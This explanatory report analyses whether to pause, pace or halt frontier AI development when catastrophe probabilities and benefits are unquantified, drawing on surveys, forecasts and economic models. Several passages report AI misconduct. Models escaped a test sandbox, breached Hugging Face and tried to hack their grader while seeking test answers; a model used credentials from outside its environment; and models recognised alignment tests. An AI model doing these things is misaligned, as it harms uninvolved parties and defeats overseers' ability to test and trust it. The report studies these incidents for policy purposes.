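# Cost-benefit analysis of halting frontier AI development when the risks are unquantified

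## What is being decided, and what does "unquantified" mean?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and frontier AI development is the work of building stronger ones. Since 2023, researchers, company heads and legislators have argued over whether that work should continue at full speed, slow down, or stop. Those who want it to continue cite benefits to medicine, science and economic growth, while those who want it to stop cite a possible catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control caused by AI.

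Cost-benefit analysis is a common method for choices of this kind. The analyst lists the possible outcomes of each option, values each one, weights it by its probability and compares the totals. The method is hard to apply here because nobody has measured the probability of the catastrophe or has good measurements of the benefits of stronger AI.

### Four options

Public argument often runs together proposals that would stop quite different things. It helps to separate four.

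| Option | What stops | What goes on | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Nothing | Building stronger systems; use of existing ones | No end |
| Pace | Growth in capability above a chosen speed | Building stronger systems, more slowly; use of existing ones | When the limits change |
| Pause | Building more capable systems | Use of existing systems; safety research | At a set date or condition, followed by a new decision |
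| Halt | Building more capable systems | Use of existing systems; safety research | No planned end |

Frontier AI development can continue under a good deal of regulation. In the summer of 2026, the US government held back or restricted several new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Those measures controlled who could use finished models but left the companies free to train new ones.

Pacing limits the speed of the training itself. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development, describes several ways to do it. A government could require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to run existing models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Or it could let companies use a model in their AI research only after a set time,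 perhaps nine months, has passed since the model finished training.

The same group's simplest measure is a temporary pause during which nobody could train a frontier model and companies would use all their computing power to serve existing models. Customers would keep the systems they have, and companies would keep earning. Some progress would continue, because engineers would still find cheaper ways to run old models and companies might produce training data for later use.

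Unlike a pause, a halt has no planned end, though the two can look identical on the day they start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a treaty that would stop dangerous gains in capability while keeping current, safe applications available. The treaty would last until development could proceed without risks such as extinction, and nobody can say when that would be.

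Existing systems stay in use under all four options, so a halt gives up only the benefits that better AI would add.

### How the choice became a live one

The best-known early proposal was a pause. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The institute counts 31,810 signatures. The laboratories did not pause. In September 2025 the institute published a shorter statement that proposed something closer to a halt. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

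*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed entirely by employees of frontier AI companies, says that the leading developers believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. An early version of the page lists 1,171 signatories, while Willison (2026) gives 1,324. They include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

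The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that many of them do not want a pause but want the option to slow down later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI similarly said in a company statement that the world may at some point need to pace the rate of advance (reproduced in Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

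The letter came after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models were searching for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that incident, and the second was that AI had begun, around the summer, to speed up the building of its own successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

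Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so researchers would have had little to study. He thinks today's models give researchers plenty to study, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment (making an AI system's goals match what its developers intend) could greatly reduce the danger. His case for delay therefore depends on how people would use the time, and any estimate of a pause's value has to account for that.

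In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and partly because he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit would be a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly stronger new model to improve future ones.

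Anthropic adopted an experimental 14-day wait, which could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

People who favour stopping consider this very little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models remain before the point of no return, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days. Six is his guess, and he thinks it may be too high. He also assumes that no progress happens during each wait, which is generous to Anthropic because the rule as Amodei states it lets researchers keep working without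 the new model. Häggström compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where he would stop the car rather than just slow down.

A bill in Congress combines two of the options, a halt and a pause. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would ban developing or deploying any AI system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the ban also covers "precursor" traits, including the capacity to deceive humans or to help design weapons of mass destruction.

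When the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. By the end of November, with power in Washington about to shift, Lotz described calls for new restrictions as growing.

### Expected value, risk and uncertainty

The usual way to compare options with uncertain results is by expected value: the average of the possible outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability. If an option has n possible outcomes with values v₁ to vₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, which add up to 1, then

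expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ.

Suppose a game pays $60 when a die shows a six and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is 1/6 × $60 + 5/6 × $0 = $10. No single throw pays $10, but someone who played thousands of times would average close to $10 per throw. Humanity cannot repeat its choice about frontier AI development thousands of times, so the probabilities in that choice express how likely each outcome seems on the evidence, and the expected value is a way to weigh the stakes against each other.

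In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where people can measure those probabilities and "uncertainty" for cases where they cannot. A champagne maker faces risk because he does not know which bottles will burst, but knows from experience roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as a fixed cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory faces uncertainty because his situation is too unlike any others to yield such a figure. Later writers call this Knightian uncertainty, deep uncertainty or ambiguity, the term used from here on.

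Some decision theorists reject the distinction between quantified and unquantified risks. They argue that a person can always name the odds at which they would bet, so a probability is always available. That is true of each individual, but different people can name different odds. A government deciding for millions would still have to choose whose odds to use, or find a rule that works without odds.

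### Three gaps in the downside

Frontier AI is clearly a case of what Frank Knight called uncertainty, where probabilities can't be measured, rather than risk, where they can. But "unquantified" can mean three things, and each creates a problem for a different part of the expected-value formula.

The probability p may be missing. There have been no AI catastrophes from which to estimate a frequency, and people who work close to the technology disagree widely. Cappelletti reports that Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who supports the Sanders–Casar bill, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome on the present path. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. He also objects to treating AI as a gamble with fixed odds, since the odds depend on how people build the systems. The objection is a good one, but it makes the analyst's work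 harder because each option needs its own probability.

The AI Futures Project's ideal regime would cap the existential risk a company may create, for instance at 1% a month, based on a weighted average of several outside assessors' estimates. The group concedes that these estimates are subjective and that companies would press the assessors for low figures.

The value of v may be missing too. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Sanders has spoken of an event on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. Scher and colleagues write about extinction. These losses differ by many orders of magnitude, so a probability of "an AI disaster" means little until someone says which loss it refers to. Defining the disaster as extinction or permanent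 loss of control, as above, removes part of the confusion. It still leaves open how bad extinction is, which depends heavily on whether people who do not yet exist count.

Last, the sum may omit an outcome because nobody has thought of it. Developers look for dangers mainly by testing for them, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, notes that such testing relies on anticipating known risks. It breaks down once a system can outdo its designers in complexity and creativity. The Hugging Face breach is a small example, since the harm arose during a safety-relevant test and fell on a company that had no part in it. An analyst can guess at an uncertain probability or loss and then vary the guess, but leaving an outcome off the list has the same effect on the total as assuming it cannot happen.

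### The benefits are uncertain too

The benefits of continuing frontier AI development are uncertain, as are the risks. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He is well informed, but he also runs a company that sells AI, and no one has a record of comparable technologies to check his forecast against. A halt would also leave some of AI's benefits in place. The signatories of the 2023 letter expected a long "AI summer" in which society would benefit from the systems it already had, and Casar, who wants a pause on the most advanced systems, still hopes for medical breakthroughs from AI. The benefit lost to a halt is the difference between what stronger systems would achieve and what people could still get out of existing ones, and that difference is harder to estimate than either amount.

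### State hazard and step hazard

How delay affects risk depends on the source of the risk. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the risks of remaining in a given state from the risks of moving out of it.

A tenant in a flat with faulty wiring faces some chance of a fire every month, so the total risk grows with the length of the stay. This is a state hazard. To leave, the tenant must drive a loaded van across town, with some chance of a crash. This is a step hazard, because the risk comes with the move itself, whether it happens in March or in June. Waiting until June adds three months of fire risk and does not by itself make the drive safer. The wait may be worth it if the tenant uses the time to have the van's brakes repaired.

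State hazard is the risk that builds up with time spent at a given level of technology. It includes the misuse of existing AI systems and dangers, such as pandemics, that better technology might help prevent. Step hazard is the risk that comes with each advance to a more capable system, whatever its speed. For example, the new system might have goals its developers did not intend and the means to pursue them. A halt avoids future steps and prolongs the present state. A pause postpones the next step, and makes it safer only if safety progress continues in the meantime. Safety progress is the rate at which research lowers the probability that a given system causes catastrophe.

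### A running example

This report illustrates the arguments with one set of invented numbers. Staying at today's level of AI is worth 100, advancing successfully to much more capable AI is worth 150, and catastrophe is worth 0. The units have no meaning outside the example, and nobody has estimated any of the three values.

In its simplest form, the example compares a halt, which yields 100 for certain, with continuing, which yields either 150 or 0. The expected value of continuing depends on the probability of catastrophe, which the example doesn't specify. This form assumes that today's AI carries no state hazard and that the advance happens in a single step. It also ignores timing, so a success twenty years late counts for as much as one tomorrow.

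## How well can the probability of catastrophe be estimated?

The running example does not specify the probability of catastrophe. Researchers have tried to estimate it mainly by asking AI scientists, experienced forecasters, the public and, more recently, AI systems. The median estimates range from far below 1% to about 50%.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to what catastrophe means here. Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question.

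| Cause and time limit in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers to the first version and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%, so a headline figure of 5% leaves out most of the variation.

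The three medians also seem inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it cannot be more likely than the whole category, yet its median is 10% and the category's is 5%. Adding a limit of 100 years should lower the answer if any of the risk comes later, but the median stayed at 5%. Different people answered each version, so no respondent contradicted themselves. Still, many probably picked a round number that felt small but worrying.

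Respondents also assigned probabilities totaling 100% to the possible long-run effects of human-level AI. The median probability of extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, was again 5%. Even so, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

A common objection to the survey is that worried researchers were more likely to take part. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, addresses this in its *FAQ*. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, but the invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered a first question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%.

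That last finding is good evidence against bias, but it also means that the typical answer hardly depends on whether the person has thought about the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, so their technical skill alone does not qualify them to forecast how AI will affect the world.

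The answer depends on who is asked, far more than the survey's critics feared. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event at Harvard University, asked a nearly identical question beforehand, gave a median answer in the 40–60% band. They had chosen to come, and the wording differed slightly, so the figure mostly reflects who attended.

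Estimates from AI systems probably do not provide independent evidence. Kauk put the first version of the question to 241 language models. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. The explanations in 18% of answers referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models' estimates probably reflect what people have published.

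### A tournament and a panel

Surveys collect quick answers, so the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a slower exercise called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting short-term political and economic events. Participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and revised their forecasts.

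The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so for the long-range questions it rewarded participants for predicting what the others would answer, a method called reciprocal scoring.

In May and June 2026 the institute asked a newer panel similar questions, this time separately for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table compares the tournament's medians, from Hadshar, with the panel's, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

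| Forecasters | Event caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
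| Experts, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people die within five years | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die within five years | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In 2022, AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 about eight times as high as superforecasters did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, did not materially change either group's estimates. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since no outcome would soon prove them wrong.

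Some of the short-range questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. For example, the experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and the superforecasters had given it 2.3%.

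That is a reason to discount the superforecasters' low figures, at least where they rest on slow progress. But across all 38 resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy did not correlate with views on extinction risk. The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk, though among the AI experts this top group was only five people.

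### How the question moves the answer

The estimated probability depends heavily on which event counts as a catastrophe. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but a 0.38% chance that it would cause near-extinction. In 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome, which was defined to include any financial loss above $100 billion.

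Questions about deaths also exclude some of the outcomes people fear. If AI took permanent control but left everyone alive, that should count as a catastrophe in the 2023 survey of researchers but not in the forecasting tournament. So part of the gap between the survey's 5% and the tournament's 0.38% comes from asking about different events rather than from disagreement about AI.

The time horizon has an even larger effect. The AI experts in the tournament put extinction at 0.02% by 2030 and 3% by 2100, 150 times as much. Both they and the superforecasters gave higher estimates when told to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can fully substitute for human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered this follow-up, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 2% to 6% for the experts and from 0.225% to 1% for the superforecasters.

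How a question is asked can affect a probability estimate more than the subject does. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* highlighted a side experiment in which the institute questioned college graduates who were neither experts nor superforecasters. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median probability of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. The institute then showed the same group examples of rare events, such as dying from lightning, and asked for the probability as "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

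The lightning example may have pulled the second answer down, and a percentage scale may have pulled the first one up. An employee of the institute, commenting personally, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most of its experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters should be more comfortable with probabilities than the public. That seems likely, but a much smaller effect could still change the estimates by a factor of a hundred.

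Individual statements are even harder to compare. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. Any reading of "high" is far above the 1% by 2030 that the 2026 panel gave even under rapid progress, though the panel was asked about deaths rather than takeover. The AI Futures Project uses a 75% chance of takeover at full speed, but only as an example. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds a model on that figure and treats it as a judgment rather than an estimate from data.

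### The case against using these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should disregard all of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they look for a way a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic and find none that works.

An insurer can justify its estimate of a driver's crash risk by pointing to how often similar drivers, the reference class, have crashed. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

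A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them, because physics relates an asteroid's size to how often one hits and how much damage it does. There is no comparable theory of how AI development and its governance will go.

The remaining way to judge an estimate is by the forecaster's track record, but no track record will ever be long enough to show whether a forecaster overstates very small risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Such events almost never happen, so her error barely affects her score. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that being 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster score better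 would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

They also think the estimates are biased upwards. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The tournament provides some support for this. About 42% of its experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement much concerned with such risks, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. A common scoring rule also pushes estimates up, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens.

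Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a guess is not such a reason. They therefore reject restrictions on AI development and favour policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. They do not object to forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's effect on jobs, where forecasters can build a track record.

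### Replies to the critique

AI Impacts concedes that its respondents' guesses are probably not reliable forecasts, but argues that policy relies on guesses anyway. A government that lets frontier AI development continue is acting as if the risk is small enough to be worth taking, whether or not anyone has written down an estimate, and a written estimate at least lets other people dispute it.

A reader of the essay made the related objection that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or, as they also claim, likely to increase the risk. The reader agreed that a policy should do some good if the risk is negligible, but asked why it should not also have to do some good if the risk is high.

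The essay places the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. This is probably the real point of disagreement, and no forecast can resolve it. People who would die in a catastrophe could reasonably say that they are owed a justification too, and that an optimistic guess is no better than a pessimistic one.

The estimates can also help rule out policies even if no single estimate is trusted. Someone who believes only that the probability lies between 0.3% and 30% can reject any policy that makes sense only if the probability is below one in a million, or only if it is above 50%. Many policies may remain, and choosing among them requires a further rule.

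Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the bottom of the range is also a guess. By their argument, nobody can use track records to distinguish a forecaster who is right to say 0.3% from one who should have said one in a million. So the range is only as reliable as the argument for its lower end.

A cost-benefit analysis needs a probability of catastrophe for each option, but every survey figure so far is a single probability that mixes the options together. Suppose a forecaster says 1% because she expects governments to stop dangerous projects in time. If a government used her 1% as a reason not to act, the assumption behind it would no longer hold. The tournament's forecasters disagreed about whether regulation would succeed, so their medians reflect expected regulation to an unknown degree.

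### Why very low estimates are hard to sustain

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer an argument that bears on the lower end. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster has really calculated it on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Call the disaster X and the soundness of the argument A. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

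Suppose a report puts a disaster at one in a billion. The reasoning looks solid, and a reader gives it only one chance in a thousand of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the reader still thinks the disaster unlikely and again says one in a thousand. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

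One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that a scientific risk report is wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate from a statistical model that journals would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if all journals received the scrutiny that top journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth, and puts the chance of an error in its safety assessment at around one in 10 or one in 100.

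Doubt about an argument can raise or lower an estimate. When the estimate is close to zero, doubt will usually raise it, because nearly any alternative is higher. The same reasoning lowers an estimate close to 100%, so it should also make anyone who is certain that AI will end in catastrophe less confident.

This makes a one-in-a-million probability of catastrophe hard to defend for AI. The collider's assessors could rely on well-tested physics, while a confident case for the safety of future AI has to rest on much less. A second, independent argument for safety would help, because both arguments would have to fail before the conclusion lost its support.

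The correction hardly affects the figures most people give, since a small error term might turn 10% into 10.001%. It also does not show how high the risk is, because the answer of one in a million came directly from the reader's guess about what happens if the report is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that any model may be mistaken and take this as further support for their view, because no model can calculate the chance of its own failure. They are right that the result is still a guess, but anyone who guesses a very small number has to give a reason for it. Whether very small probabilities of enormous losses should decide policy is a separate question.

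### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 can change

New evidence changes a probability by multiplying its odds:

new odds = old odds × (how likely the evidence is if catastrophe is coming ÷ how likely it is if not).

Amodei regards the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as a serious warning, because the AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that such an incident is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Someone who began with a 5% probability of catastrophe would move from odds of 1 to 19 to odds of 2 to 19, or 9.5%. Someone who began at 0.38% would move to about 0.76%. Both estimates roughly double, but the first is still more than ten times the second.

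The factor of two is debatable. Amodei fears what more capable agents with the same motives could do, and he says similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company. But the breach did little damage, and it frightened people into proposing safeguards, including Amodei's own plan. Some of the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules like these before a very large one happened. An incident can therefore be evidence that AI systems may behave worse than expected, and also that people will be less careless about them.

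The speed of AI progress is easier to measure. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 2026 panel answered before most of this was known, and its two scenarios give an idea of how much the speed of progress should matter.

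A person who held the panel's median views would put the probability that AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If she thought these two scenarios equally likely and ignored anything in between, her overall probability would be 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%. If the new measurements persuaded her that rapid progress was 90% likely, it would rise to 9.2%, and if they made her certain, it would reach 10%. To go higher, she would have to believe that rapid progress is more dangerous than she had thought, and a measurement of speed alone gives her no reason to.

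Alignment tests address that danger more directly, but their results are becoming harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's new model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. This looks like progress, but a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would get the same score as one that always behaves well. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of the new model considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

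## What would a halt cost?

A cost-benefit analysis needs an estimate of what people would give up by halting, as well as the probability of catastrophe. In the running example, a successful advance is worth 150 and staying at today's AI is worth 100. If the advance would have succeeded, people give up 50 by halting, because they still have the 100 from today's AI.

### Lost benefits and late benefits

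A halt gives up the benefits of stronger AI for as long as it lasts, possibly permanently, while a pause delays them. Suppose the example's values are spread evenly over fifty years, so that today's AI yields 2 a year and stronger AI yields 3. A halt lasting all fifty years gives up 1 a year, or 50 in total, while a one-year pause gives up 1. Counting the full 50 against a one-year pause overstates the loss by a factor of fifty, unless the pause turns into a halt.

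A similar mistake is to count the benefits of existing models as lost in a pause, even though those models would stay in use. Their benefits will probably grow, since many firms are still working out how to use AI. Ten-year forecasts of AI's contribution to the economy usually include this growth, so a pause could eliminate only part of the forecast gains.

A delayed benefit can arrive too late for some people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The cost of a delay should include deaths like his that happen between when a cure would have arrived and when it does.

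Economic growth makes the cost of a halt harder to calculate. If stronger AI would make the economy grow by 3% a year instead of 2%, a one-year pause leaves output about 1% lower than it would have been every year until the economy catches up. It might catch up quickly, because researchers would return to better chips and a stock of untested ideas. It would also catch up if growth eventually reaches a limit. A reader of the interview *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* made this point, citing a 2014 essay in which Paul Christiano argues that material progress must stop at some point. A pause would then only delay when people reach the limit.

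### Modest growth and explosive growth

The usual reference for low estimates is *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would profitably take on within ten years by the average saving on those tasks:

productivity gain = 4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66% over ten years.

The 4.6% is the product of two estimates, that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that using it would be profitable for about 23% of those. The 14.4% comes from experiments in which AI cut the labour cost of office tasks by about 27%, which is a smaller saving overall because labour is roughly half of total cost. An earlier draft of the paper estimated a gain of 0.71%. Acemoglu thought even 0.66% was probably too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and he put the likely gain below 0.53%.

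Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), using the same formula but a different reading of the evidence on tasks and savings. They estimated between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra growth a year. Their median of 0.68 is about ten times Acemoglu's figure, so the formula can produce almost any modest estimate, depending on the inputs. The experiments behind those inputs used chatbots from around 2022 and 2023, which could not carry out long tasks on their own as today's agents do, so Acemoglu's total is hard to defend as a forecast from 2026 onwards.

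At the other extreme, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumed that AI raises growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. He chose 10% to give AI the benefit of the doubt. After forty years, an economy growing at 2% is e^(0.02 × 40) ≈ 2.2 times its original size, and one growing at 10% is e^(0.10 × 40) ≈ 55 times. In a standard growth model, 10% growth would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now.

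Much of the gap between 0.66% in a decade and 10% in a year comes from whether AI is assumed to speed up invention. Acemoglu assumes in his calculation that it does existing work more cheaply but has no effect on the pace of invention. In Jones's example, AI does the inventing, so each year's discoveries raise the base from which the next year's growth starts.

The other important assumption concerns bottlenecks, the steps that AI does not speed up. If AI affects a share s of the time a process takes, and makes that share k times faster, then

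overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k).

If AI did half the work instantly, the whole process would be only twice as fast. Explosive growth requires AI to do nearly all the work, both in research and in the factories, laboratories and building sites that turn research into goods.

Programming offers some of the best evidence on how much AI raises productivity. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes they proposed doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads.

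A bottleneck could produce this pattern. If writing code took 36% of the time needed to release a program, and AI made it 2.8 times faster while everything else took as long as before, releases would rise by 30%. This is a reason to doubt forecasts that treat a gain on one task as a gain for the whole economy. The pattern is weaker evidence about the future, since stronger models may also take over the testing, review and planning that slow releases. Some of the extra code may also have gone into useful internal tools that nobody releases.

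In the *Cheeky Pint* interview, Amodei described caution as accepting 9% growth instead of 10% and using the difference to buy insurance against AI's risks. One percent of today's world output of about $120 trillion is $1.2 trillion. But his comparison is about slowing down in a world already growing explosively, so it does not give the cost of a halt, which might prevent that growth from starting.

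### Medicine

Health deserves separate treatment because people value extra money less as they get richer, while an extra year of life keeps its value. Jones shows how much this matters. Let c be a person's consumption as a multiple of today's US average, and let death count as 0. Under one common assumption about preferences, a year of life is then worth

7 − 1/c.

Under one common assumption, a year of life is worth 6 units today and 6.98 if consumption rises 55-fold, and no amount of wealth can raise its value above 7. For someone with forty years to live, unlimited wealth would add one unit per year, or 40 in total, which is less than the value of seven extra years at today's standard of living. Under another common assumption, in which the value of a year rises with the logarithm of consumption, the 55-fold increase raises it from 6 to 10. Longer lives are valuable under either assumption,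 but the benefit of growth depends heavily on which one describes human preferences, and economists have not settled that.

Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000. At that rate, one more year of life for a million Americans is worth $250 billion. The entire productivity gain that Acemoglu estimates AI will bring over ten years, applied to a US economy of about $30 trillion, comes to roughly $200 billion a year.

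Amodei makes the largest claim about health, forecasting cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. Chronic diseases such as cancer and heart disease kill more than 40 million people a year, according to the World Health Organization. If stronger AI could prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 20 million preventable deaths. This calculation assumes that slow discovery is what holds medicine back.

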